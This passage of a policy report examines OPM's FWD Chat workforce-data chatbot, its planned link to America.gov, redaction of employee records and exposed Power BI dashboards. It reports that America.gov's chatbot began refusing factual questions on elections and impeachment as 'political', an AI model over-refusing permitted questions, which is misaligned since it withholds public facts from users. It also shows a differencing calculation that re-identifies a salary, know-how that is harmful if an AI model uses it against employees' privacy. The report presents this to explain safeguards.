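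That reason is weaker than it sounds, since SQL also works on a table of totals. If OPM gave the chatbot a table with each agency's hours of administrative leave per month, it could add up the hours or find the agency with the most. It couldn't answer questions the table doesn't cover, such as how much leave nurses under 30 took. The model would also have more tables to confuse. Those are good reasons to start with three datasets, but they don't prevent OPM from adding more, and Starr's "not yet" implies that it may.

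A head count can be misleading without leave data. GAO found that Agriculture had 93,418 employees at the end of June 2025, and that 14,175 of them, about one in seven, had spent at least 60 hours of their last full pay period on administrative leave. FWD Chat could report the head count correctly, but a user would need the leave chart to learn that many of those employees were doing little or no work and had in effect already left.

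The recruitment charts are also more current than the chatbot. OPM has refreshed the recruitment data every day since 7 October 2026, while the records that FWD Chat uses are usually more than a month old. The Federal Recruitment page is therefore the better place to find out which agencies are advertising for nurses now.

### Kluger's complaint and OPM's case for transparency

Kluger's criticism goes beyond one missing number. He told FedScoop that he was "impressed and appreciative" of OPM's commitment to transparent and accessible data, but wished the agency were also committed to evidence-based policy and dialogue with the public.

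OPM has a strong case on transparency. When the FWD site opened, OPM pointed to the site's person-level data, new datasets and monthly updates. Kupor, OPM's director, called the site "a major step forward for accountability and data-driven decision-making", according to MeriTalk. GAO's count of probationary departures supports that claim, because auditors used OPM's website to examine a policy that OPM had helped carry out.

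OPM staff told GAO that in July 2025 they interviewed researchers, journalists, agency officials and auditors about what data they wanted and what they found difficult about FedScope. FWD Chat also has a feedback button. These exchanges are about how to present data, but Kluger seems to want OPM to discuss its policies as well, and to show what evidence it has for them.

The record on that point is mixed at best. OPM ordered agencies to review their probationary employees in January 2025, and 21 months later its chatbot couldn't provide the number who had lost their jobs. OPM's plans for the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which asks staff about their work and their managers, also support Kluger. *OPM proposes ‘decentralized’ FEVS with fewer questions and less transparency* (Wagner, 2026) reports that under a July 2026 proposal, agencies would run their own surveys with fewer questions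 and few rules about what to publish. The survey is one of the few sources that could help explain why people resign, and comparing agencies would become harder if each asked different questions.

Kluger worked for a Democratic administration and may object to the policies as much as to the lack of evidence for them. But OPM could address much of the complaint without changing any policy, by publishing a count of terminations during probation. Supporters and critics could then argue from the same number.

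### Why a refusal needs a reason

FedScoop doesn't report what FWD Chat told Kluger, so the chatbot may have explained itself well. The explanation matters because a user's best next step depends on why the question failed:

| Question | Why FWD Chat can't answer it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| How many probationary employees did agencies fire in 2025? | The published separation categories are too broad | GAO's count from agencies |
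| What share of federal employees are Black? | OPM removed the field | Archived figures for September 2024 |
| How much administrative leave did an agency use? | The data is outside the chatbot's datasets | The chart on the FWD site |
| What was an agency's turnover rate? | The chatbot can't combine tables | Two separate questions and some division |

A bare "I can't answer that" doesn't distinguish among the four cases. Someone asking about leave might give up even though the chart is on the same website, while someone asking about race might keep rewording a question that can't be answered in any form. Someone asking about a controversial subject may assume that OPM is hiding the answer. Sometimes the chatbot can't answer because of a deliberate decision by OPM, and users should be able to tell those cases from ordinary technical limits.

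Knowing why a question went unanswered would also help OPM, which is watching unanswered questions to decide what to improve. Failed questions about leave are a job for the chatbot's engineers, but those about race call for a different decision.

OPM should write these explanations itself. A language model asked why it can't answer a question may give a plausible but wrong reason, such as telling Kluger that agencies don't record terminations during probation. The common cases are few enough for OPM to prepare a short text for each. For Kluger's question, it could read: "The public data groups terminations during probation with other separations, so it doesn't show how many there were. GAO has published a count based on agency records."

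Such a note takes no position on the firings, so Starr's rule against commentary shouldn't prevent it. The rule also shouldn't prevent FWD Chat from explaining why the demographic fields are missing. OPM already states on its website that it left them out because of presidential directives, and FWD Chat could repeat that sentence when asked.

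## The America.gov chatbot and the planned link to FWD Chat

OPM plans to connect FWD Chat to America.gov, a chatbot for the whole federal government that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026, eight days before FWD Chat came out. People may eventually be able to get FWD Chat's answers through America.gov, which covers far more subjects and will probably have a much larger audience. America.gov answers from government web pages, while FWD Chat calculates its answers from records.

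### What America.gov does

America.gov opens with a box for questions, much like ChatGPT. Users can type, speak or attach a file, and they don't need an account. As Scribner reported in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026), the chatbot explains how to do things like replace a Social Security card, register to vote or compare Medicare plans. It declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. When Axios tried one of the site's own suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the chatbot first refused to give investment advice, then listed methods families use.

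The site advertises that it turns "29,000 websites into one" and that every answer links to its official sources. The number indicates how much the chatbot covers, but not how current those websites are or how well the chatbot finds the right page. It is unclear whether OPM's workforce data site is one of the 29,000.

The National Design Studio, a White House team, built America.gov, which GSA runs. The studio came out of an August 2025 executive order, *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design*, which said that government websites lagged behind in "usability and aesthetics". Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, leads the studio as the government's chief design officer. The studio lists OPM's retirement website among its selected work, so it already has some experience with the agency.

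According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, Gebbia told CNBC that the site uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and Google confirmed its part in a blog post. How the site divides the chatbot's work between the two models is not public.

For now, America.gov mainly answers questions and sends people to the right website. According to the site, users will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. In FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026), Mary Bati, the studio's chief information officer, expects online passport applications to start in December 2026 and to be open to the "vast majority of Americans" by the end of 2027. Applicants will prove who they are through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service.

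Bati also said that the White House, the studio and GSA "don't own" the functions people will reach through America.gov. For example, the State Department will host the passport system and decide who gets a passport, and America.gov will be a "doorway" to it. If the same division of responsibility applied to workforce data, OPM would keep running FWD Chat and America.gov would bring it more users.

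### What the executive order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14432 at the launch. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a blog post that goes through the order by section, quotes its description of America.gov as "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government". The main requirements fall on three sets of officials:

- **GSA** must make Login.gov the sign-in service for America.gov.
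- **Agencies** must finish connecting their own services to Login.gov, as an earlier White House memo already required.
- **OMB** has 90 days to tell agencies how to connect to America.gov. Counting from the signing, that gives it until 28 December 2026.

The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year. It leaves out the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service. It also rules out "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.

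Any detailed deadlines for agencies will probably come in OMB's memo. It is unclear whether the order will oblige OPM to connect FWD Chat, because OPM has not published how many people use it. If the tool has fewer than 100,000 users a year, the planned link may be OPM's own choice. The exclusion of the Department of War presumably applies to services the department runs, so it shouldn't stop OPM from answering questions about the department's civilian staff.

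The sign-in rules should matter even less. The earlier memo, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, by OMB director Vought (2026), applies to public websites where people have to sign in to use a service, so it doesn't cover statistics that anyone can look up without an account.

Section 2(e), which also bears on any chatbot that answers through America.gov, states that the "super intelligence" used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. A separate order in the same issue of the Federal Register directs the executive branch to use that term for artificial intelligence. The first two days tested the commitment to transparency fairly severely.

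### How the answers changed in the first days

On launch day, reporters asked America.gov about subjects on which Trump disputes the official record. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports the answers the Associated Press received. The chatbot said official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome". When asked about Trump running in 2028, it cited the constitutional limit of two terms. It attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, the name Trump had replaced.

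Democrats enjoyed the chatbot's answers. Senator Adam Schiff wrote, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration," above a screenshot of the chatbot naming Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election.

The chatbot began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot declined to answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record.

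The next morning, responses differed between users. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, describes a refusal at around 9:15 that classed election results as "political commentary". An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from just after the launch.

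Reporters also got different results on inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relays an account by Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker. On Tuesday the chatbot told Dale that Trump did not inherit the worst inflation in history, and on Wednesday it wouldn't answer. Yet The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes a Wednesday answer that rejected a very similar claim about inflation under Biden. The two questions had different wording, and the reporters may have asked them hours apart.

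### Whether the White House interfered

Dale concluded that the administration seemed to have altered the chatbot so that it would stop contradicting Trump's false claims. The White House did not confirm or deny this. In a statement to Axios, it promised updates that would give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". That promise is hard to reconcile with the chatbot's refusal to give an election result that it had correctly taken from federal sources the day before. The statement also cited no rule that would require the refusals, such as the administration's guidance to agencies on "unbiased AI".

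David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, gave Axios innocent explanations. A language model's output varies between attempts, so it may answer a question it treats as borderline political one time and refuse it the next. Gemini and Grok may also differ in which questions they refuse. The site reuses some stored answers for up to two hours, so two people who ask at the same moment can get responses written at different times.

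These explanations fit Wednesday's mixture of answers and refusals better than they fit the sudden start of refusals on Tuesday. A deliberate change could also produce a mixture if answers were stored, since some users would keep getting the old response until it expired. It seems more likely than not that someone tightened the chatbot's instructions during the launch and someone later loosened them.

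That still wouldn't prove political interference. A service for passports and Medicare has good reason to avoid politics, and the site's help page already ruled out "campaign or party information". A hurried instruction to avoid politics could easily have blocked plain facts by accident. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation told Axios that the pattern could be chance, but that the restrictions could also be pushing answers toward what the president or his party wants. The rest of Weissert's headline in Fortune attributes the refusals to the White House, but the article reports only that the answers changed.

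Publishing the chatbot's instructions, with a dated record of changes, would settle most of this. GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the instructions, and the chatbot refused to share them.

The episode matters for workforce data because many questions about federal jobs are politically charged. "How many people did agencies fire in 2025?" is a factual question about a heavily disputed personnel policy of Trump's second term. If America.gov's instructions class it as political, the chatbot may refuse to answer even though OPM has relevant figures.

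### What OPM has said about the link

OPM has said very little about the planned link. In its October article on the launch, FedScoop reported, based on Starr's emailed answers, that FWD Chat "is planned for integration" with America.gov. The quoted phrase is the reporter's, not Starr's. The article gives no date or design, and doesn't make clear whether work had started.

No sign of progress has appeared since. In the interview that FedScoop covered on 5 November, Bati talked about Login.gov, passports, Medicare and Social Security, but the article doesn't mention OPM's data. Bati did say that the studio keeps working with agencies to "expose some of the services they have available", which could include FWD Chat. OPM's November release notes list no work on the link.

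A short delay is unsurprising because OPM was still collecting feedback on the beta in early November, and OMB's instructions to agencies may not arrive until late December. An agency that built a connection before then might have to rebuild it.

### Web pages and database queries

The two chatbots produce numbers in different ways. GSA has not published America.gov's design, but tools of this kind usually search a collection of web pages and have a language model write an answer from the most relevant passages, so any number they give has to be on a page already. FWD Chat can produce a number that nobody has published, because the database calculates it when the user asks.

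| | America.gov | FWD Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Source | About 29,000 government websites | OPM's three record-level datasets |
| Models | Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| Where a number comes from | Usually the text of a page | A calculation in SQL |
| What the user can check | Links to the source pages | The query and the resulting table |
| A typical mistake | Repeating an outdated figure | Answering a slightly different question |

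America.gov can give the average salary of federal nurses in Ohio only if an official page states it. Otherwise, it might offer a national figure or an old one. FWD Chat can calculate the average from the salaries of all the nurses recorded in Ohio. If someone asks how to apply for a nursing job, America.gov should find the answer easily, but FWD Chat can't help because its records contain nothing about how to apply.

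A link would therefore fill a gap in America.gov and bring FWD Chat to people who have never heard of OPM. It could also improve answers that America.gov already gives. If someone asks how many people work for the federal government, the chatbot may well find a total on an official page, but government websites contain many totals, from different years and with different definitions. Some include the Postal Service or the military, while OPM's includes neither. Linking to a good source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In the IMF's small test of ChatGPT, loading the right report did not lead to the right figures.

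### Three possible designs

OPM and GSA could join the two chatbots in at least three ways. All three are possibilities, and neither agency has said which it prefers. They differ in how much of the information around a number would still reach the user:

| Possible design | Would users see the query? | Would they see the data month? | Would they see warnings about missing records? |
|---|---|---|---|
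| America.gov links to FWD Chat | Yes, after they click and ask | Yes, in FWD Chat's panel | Only if the page they land on shows them |
| America.gov passes the question to FWD Chat | Only if OPM sends it and America.gov displays it | Only if both systems keep it | Only if OPM attaches them and America.gov keeps them |
| America.gov queries the data itself | Only if GSA builds its own display | Only if GSA adds it | Probably not, unless GSA copies them from OPM |

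With a link, America.gov would recognize a question about the federal workforce and send the user to FWD Chat, much as it already does for other subjects. This would be cheap and quick to build, and FWD Chat, including its explanation panel, would work exactly as it does now.

The disadvantage is that the user has to click and probably retype the question. Some people won't bother, especially if America.gov has already offered a number from a web page. OPM could reduce the effort by letting America.gov include the question in the link, so that FWD Chat opens with the question already in the box.

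A link could also take users directly to the chatbot, so they would miss the home page's warning banner about incomplete data unless OPM also shows it there.

**Passing the question on.** The user would stay on America.gov while the two systems worked together in the background:

1. America.gov's model recognizes a question about the federal workforce.
2. It sends the question to FWD Chat.
3. FWD Chat writes and runs a query.
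4. FWD Chat returns the result.
5. America.gov displays it.

OPM would have to build a new connection for this, because its current API supplies whole data files and has no function for answering questions.

What the user learns depends mostly on the last two steps. If someone asked how many civilians work for the Army, FWD Chat might return something like this invented response:

```
answer: 187,500
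measure: number of employees
agency: Department of the Army
data month: September 2026
warning: about 10,000 records missing, mostly the Army's
query: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM employment WHERE ...
```

America.gov could show FWD Chat's full response in a box marked as OPM's. Or it could have Gemini or Grok rewrite the response in the site's usual style, and the user might see only "The Army has 187,500 civilian employees." That sentence repeats the number correctly but leaves out the month and the warning, from which a careful reader would infer that the true figure was probably higher. Starr's rule against commentary wouldn't help, because OPM can apply it only to FWD Chat's description and not to how another agency's model rewrites it.

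The second step has its own risks. People often ask follow-up questions such as "And last year?", which make no sense without the earlier conversation. America.gov would have to turn them into complete questions, and its model might fill in the wrong dates or agency. Agency names could also cause errors. On launch day the chatbot referred to the Department of Defense, but OPM's data uses "Department of War", so a query that filtered on the old name might return no employees. GPT-5.6 may well correct the name itself, but OPM should test that before relying on it.

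Errors at each step also add up. As a hypothetical example, if America.gov recognized 95 percent of workforce questions and passed them on correctly, and FWD Chat answered 90 percent of those correctly, the combined success rate would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent. Questions that America.gov failed to recognize might be the worse problem, because it would probably answer them from web pages, and users would have no reason to suspect that OPM's tool had never received them.

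When FWD Chat can't answer a question, America.gov could pass on the refusal or, sometimes better, look for an answer elsewhere. For example, FWD Chat couldn't tell Kluger how many probationary employees agencies had terminated in 2025, but GAO has published a count that America.gov might find. It might instead find GAO's larger number, which includes layoffs and expired appointments, and present that as the answer. An answer from a web page is fine if America.gov labels it as a second attempt and links to the page, so that nobody mistakes it for a calculation from OPM's records.

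America.gov could connect directly to the data and have its own models write the SQL, without using FWD Chat. GSA could either download OPM's files through the API and load them into its own database, or get permission to query OPM's database.

This would give GSA the most control over how answers look, and it could be useful if America.gov later added data from other agencies. For example, to answer a question about both hiring at the Department of Veterans Affairs and waiting times at its hospitals, one system would need access to both kinds of data.

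But GSA would have to redo much of OPM's work. OPM spent about three months on FWD Chat and has been revising it in response to user testing, and those improvements would not automatically apply to models with different instructions. America.gov and FWD Chat could then give different answers to the same question, both on official government websites.

A separate copy of the data would make such conflicts more likely. If GSA had copied the June head count in August and not replaced it after OPM's corrections, America.gov would have kept giving a total that was too low. The warnings would also be easy to lose, since OPM publishes them in its release notes and on its website, and a program that only downloads the files wouldn't collect them. Querying OPM's database directly would prevent outdated copies but not the other problems.

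### Which design is most likely

Bati describes America.gov as a doorway to systems that agencies run themselves, which suggests it will either link to FWD Chat or pass questions on to it. A link would match what the site does today, while passing questions on would fit the plan to let people finish tasks without leaving the site. A direct connection seems least likely because it would make GSA responsible for interpreting OPM's records. These inferences are based on plans for passports and benefits, and public statistics may be handled differently.

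OPM could start with a link, then move to passing questions to FWD Chat once it knows how often the tool answers correctly. In either case, it could ask GSA to display every workforce figure with its data month, any warning and a link to the full answer in FWD Chat. This would add two or three lines to the screen and let a reporter reach the query with one click.

OPM could also easily check what gets lost by putting the same questions to FWD Chat directly and through America.gov on the same day, then comparing the numbers, months and warnings. The questions should include some politically sensitive ones, such as how many people agencies have fired since January 2025, because America.gov may refuse those before they reach FWD Chat.

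## Personal information and the dashboards OPM withdrew

FWD Chat calculates its answers from the records of more than two million people. OPM removes their names and some other details before publishing the records, but a person can sometimes be recognized without a name. A related problem came up in November 2026, when Abigail Haddad found that some government dashboards made more data available than they displayed. OPM then took two of its own dashboards offline.

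### What the public may know about a federal employee

Under OPM's *Public Data Release Policy* (2024), the agency will generally disclose a current or former federal employee's name, job title, grade, position description, place of work and salary to anyone who asks. BuzzFeed News used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain federal employment records going back to 1973, which it made public as *Federal employment data from the Office of Personnel Management* (2017).

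When OPM releases a name, it generally withholds about 20 other items, including the person's Social Security number, date of birth, race, gender, disability status, health plan, performance rating and the broad type of any departure. OPM may also remove these items from records without names if they could help identify the person.

The policy also lets OPM withhold pay or bonus figures that would reveal an employee's performance rating. For example, if an agency pays a 3 percent bonus to everyone with the top rating and nothing to anyone else, a $3,000 bonus on a $100,000 salary would show that the employee received the top rating.

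The policy also helps explain why FWD Chat couldn't tell Bernhard Kluger how many probationary employees agencies had fired. OPM generally doesn't release the codes for adverse actions against individuals, such as suspensions and removals, and that list includes code 385, for termination during probation. Adding the code to the public files would therefore probably require a policy change. OPM could publish a government-wide total without one, because the policy allows summary figures unless they would identify someone, and a count of several thousand people wouldn't.

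### Sensitive agencies and occupations

OPM releases less about people whose work could put them at risk:

| Group | Examples | What OPM generally does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive agencies | FBI, Secret Service, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Bureau of Prisons | Redacts identities, office codes and details of where people work |
| Sensitive occupations, in any agency | Police, correctional officers, nuclear engineers | Redacts some or all of name, workplace, local pay area, adjusted pay and office code |
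| Department of War | All civilian staff | Forwards requests for individual records to the department |
| Internal Revenue Service | All staff | Refers requests for names to the service, which has a pseudonym program |

The list of sensitive occupations has 26 entries. OPM keeps six occupations that no longer exist on the list to protect people in older records.

Pay is among the redacted fields because it can reveal a location. Adjusted basic pay includes a supplement that depends on the local area. For example, if two agents both have base pay of $80,000, and the supplement is 20 percent in one's city and 30 percent in the other's, their adjusted pay is $96,000 and $104,000. Someone who knew the base rate could work out which city each agent worked in.

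### Redaction in the files behind FWD Chat

According to OPM, the record-level files contain no personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that can be tied to a particular person. The policy often requires OPM to replace a value with the word "REDACTED". The *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal* guide estimates that about 48 percent of employment records up to November 2025 list no state. The Department of War, which has a third of the workforce, probably accounts for much of that.

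Protecting privacy therefore makes some answers less accurate. If the state is still redacted for about 48 percent of employees, only about 1.05 million of the 2,017,021 employees in the September 2026 data have a state in their record. A correct query for the number of federal employees in Virginia could return far too few. Average salary by state, one of FWD Chat's sample questions, covers only the people whose state and pay are both visible. A table of all the states might alert the user by including a row labeled "REDACTED" with a large count, but an answer about Virginia alone would not include that row.

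On 7 October, the day FWD Chat came out, OPM began applying the same redaction rules to employees' bargaining unit status as to the name and code of the unit. It also reissued older files that day with this change. Until then, the files could apparently show the status of someone whose unit OPM had hidden. Reissuing the files doesn't change copies people have already downloaded, and the old versions may still be available through OPM's API.

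Another change may have made people easier to identify. In July 2026, OPM added a definition of "duty station city" to the data dictionary for these files. The 2024 policy describes public datasets and interactive systems that give locations no more specific than the state. If the files now give a city for unredacted records, OPM is publishing more detail than that policy describes.

### How a row without a name can point to one person

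Suppose someone asks FWD Chat about museum curators and keeps adding conditions. All the numbers here are invented:

| Group | Employees | Average salary |
|---|---|---|
| Museum curators | 400 | $98,000 |
| Museum curators in Wyoming | 3 | $96,000 |
| Museum curators in Wyoming aged 60 to 64 | 1 | $112,000 |

The last average is one person's salary, and anyone who knows the oldest curator at a federal museum in Wyoming can now identify the person in that row.

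OPM would probably release the curator's name and salary on request, but the row also contains education level and length of service. If the curator leaves, the separations file gains a row with a category such as "Quit" or "Termination". OPM generally won't release that category with a name, but a colleague can tell whose row it is. A stranger might also be able to, by matching the row to a list of names that OPM has released with job titles, workplaces and salaries.

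Small groups like this are common. The *Portal* guide counts 511 occupations and 11 age brackets. With 50 states, that makes 511 × 50 × 11 = 281,050 possible combinations, or an average of about seven employees each. Employees are spread very unevenly, so some combinations, such as nurses in their forties in Texas, contain a great many people, while many others must contain one person or nobody. Adding the file's 24 education levels produces 6.7 million combinations, more than three times the number of employees.

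A single unusual value can identify someone. The longest service in the files is 72.5 years, and very few people can have worked for the government that long.

In *FedScope Employment Cube*, a guide to older OPM records, Haddad states that "no individual employees can be identified" from them. That seems too strong. OPM's own policy allows for the possibility that someone could identify a person from a record without a name. The heavy redaction of records for police and agents reduces the risk for the people most likely to be in danger, but it does much less to protect other employees, such as a curator in Wyoming.

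### What Haddad found in Power BI dashboards

The events of November involved a different kind of system, Power BI, a Microsoft product that organizations use to turn data into interactive charts, which they can publish on the web as a dashboard. Haddad, who had helped test FWD Chat before its release, wanted the raw data behind an OPM dashboard on federal hiring. This was probably the *Federal Hiring and Selection Outcome Dashboard*, which covers how agencies assess applicants for competitive service jobs.

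FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026) reports that Haddad, with help from Anthropic's Claude, found she could directly get the data behind a dashboard. Nothing in that first dashboard looked alarming, and she told the agency what she had found. But other dashboards worked the same way, and some seemed to have much more sensitive data behind them.

Suppose an agency wants a chart of injury claims by month. Its staff load a file with one row per claim, including each person's name and diagnosis, and design a chart that shows only monthly totals, such as 14 for March. The names don't appear on the page, but the software that sends data to the chart may also send the other columns to an outsider. If the staff had loaded only the twelve monthly totals, an outsider could get nothing more than those totals.

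Haddad identified nearly 50 government dashboards that left their underlying data open and had column names that looked sensitive. The dashboards seemed to cover public housing residents, veterans, juveniles and crime victims, among others. She notified the agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks. Reporters at Scoop News Group, FedScoop's publisher, reproduced a sample of the findings without retrieving individual records.

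A column's name doesn't prove that it holds personal information. A column called "name" could hold the names of offices or be empty. The figure of nearly 50 therefore counts dashboards that needed checking, and the number that exposed personal information may be lower. It could also be higher if Haddad didn't examine every government dashboard or if some sensitive columns had harmless names.

### The cases other agencies confirmed

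FedScoop counts at least three governments or agencies that confirmed a problem after its reporters asked:

- **Utah** had a dashboard on domestic violence "lethality assessments". News From The States' *Victims are ‘slipping through the cracks’ of Utah’s domestic violence law* (2026) explains that police ask 11 questions to judge how much danger a victim is in. The state found that personal information was accessible, but saw no sign that anyone had taken it.
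- **El Paso County, Texas,** found the same problem in a dashboard of juvenile justice statistics and said it was notifying the people concerned.
- **The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)** and its occupational safety institute said on 1 December that a dashboard for the World Trade Center Health Program may have exposed personal information. The program monitors and treats people with conditions related to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The agencies have no evidence of misuse and are still working out what information was involved.

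All three dashboards are offline. The CDC's statement is weaker than the other two because the agency says only that the information "may" have been accessible, but its data could be the most extensive. CDC's *Program Statistics* describes a dashboard, probably the same one, compiled from systems that track enrollment applications, medical claims and pharmacy claims. The page also offers the statistics as a 38-page PDF of finished charts, which is less convenient to explore than a dashboard but doesn't need a connection to the underlying data.

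### The two dashboards OPM disabled

In *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*, Heckman (2026) reported on 1 December that OPM had disabled public access to two dashboards. A spokesperson called this a precaution during a review of what data the dashboards drew on and how much of it outsiders could reach. The Department of Veterans Affairs also removed dashboards after inquiries about Haddad's findings. As of 2 December, neither agency had said that personally identifiable information was present.

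In its statement, OPM did not say whether anyone outside the agency retrieved sensitive data, and no results from the review are public yet. The removal is weak evidence of a leak, because disabling a dashboard before investigating is sensible even if the data turns out to be harmless.

It is also unclear which two dashboards OPM disabled. OPM's *Data Products* lists several separate from the FWD site, including ones on how long agencies take to hire, the cybersecurity workforce and managers' satisfaction with hiring. The hiring outcomes dashboard is an obvious candidate because Haddad started with a dashboard on that subject, but she saw no red flags there.

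### Microsoft's position

Microsoft says public access to underlying datasets is a feature of Power BI, and that data owners must make sure the data contains no PII. The company had taken the same position before. The 2024 TechRadar article *Microsoft Power BI is apparently exposing user data online* covered a warning from the security firm Nokod that the problem affected "tens of thousands" of organizations.

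Haddad sees it differently. One person's mistake is a mistake, she told FedScoop, but "at this kind of scale, it's a design problem."

Microsoft is right that an agency should know what it is publishing. An agency that loads names into a public dashboard has made an error whatever the software does next. But Haddad better explains why so many agencies made the same error. People who design a chart naturally think they are publishing only the chart, and some officials were surprised to learn otherwise. The government's own guidance on Power BI, issued by CISA in 2023, doesn't appear to mention the risk. A prominent warning at the moment of publication would probably prevent many of these cases, and only Microsoft can add one for everybody.

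After the discovery, a cybersecurity center for state and local governments and an association for school technology staff both issued internal guidance warning their members. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, which runs the cybersecurity center, told FedScoop that the real risk is assuming hidden data is protected.

### Whether the problem affects FWD Chat

Neither FedScoop nor Heckman reports that FWD Chat was affected, and no other public account has linked it to the exposed dashboards. Readers could confuse the two because Heckman's headline refers to "federal workforce data", which is also the name of the site that hosts FWD Chat. The spokesperson's statement, however, was about two dashboards.

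OPM's disclosures about FWD Chat also suggest a lower risk. Starr said the chatbot leaves out administrative leave because OPM doesn't publish that data at record level, which implies that it uses only data that OPM does publish at that level. If so, someone who tricked FWD Chat into running an improper query would get only rows that anyone can already download.

That protection depends on how OPM set up the database. OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) confirms that the EHRI data warehouse also holds payroll and training records. OPM has not published enough about FWD Chat's design for outsiders to confirm that the chatbot cannot access those records.

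### Protecting people when a chatbot queries a database

A database without dates of birth can't reveal them, however a user words the question. If OPM had connected the chatbot to a database that included them and instructed the model never to display them, a user could still have asked how many museum curators in Wyoming were born on 3 May 1964. The answer "1" would have disclosed a birthday without displaying the column. OPM could have forbidden that kind of question too, but it would have had to anticipate every other kind, and the model would have had to follow the instructions every time.

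Another common safeguard is to refuse figures for very small groups, say fewer than two people. In the invented example, FWD Chat would then withhold the salary of the one curator aged 60 to 64. But a user could ask for the average of all three curators in Wyoming, $96,000, and of the two who are under 60, $88,000. Multiplying each average by the number of people and subtracting gives the missing salary:

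(3 × $96,000) − (2 × $88,000) = $112,000

A higher minimum would block this calculation, but similar subtractions work with larger groups. The rule also wouldn't affect the downloadable files, which contain the curator's row. It might still be worth having, because finding one person in a file of two million rows takes some skill, unlike asking a chatbot, and a refusal would stop a curious neighbor who wasn't prepared to work out the answer by subtraction.

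The choice of data will matter more as OPM expands the tool. If OPM adds data on administrative leave, it could load either each employee's payroll records or monthly totals for each agency. Only the payroll records could reveal that the curator in Wyoming was on leave for all of March.

OPM could check the present system without asking the chatbot any test questions, by listing every table and column that FWD Chat's database account can read and comparing that list with the files on its downloads page. Any data the account can read that isn't in those files would be a risk, even if the chatbot had never shown it to anyone.
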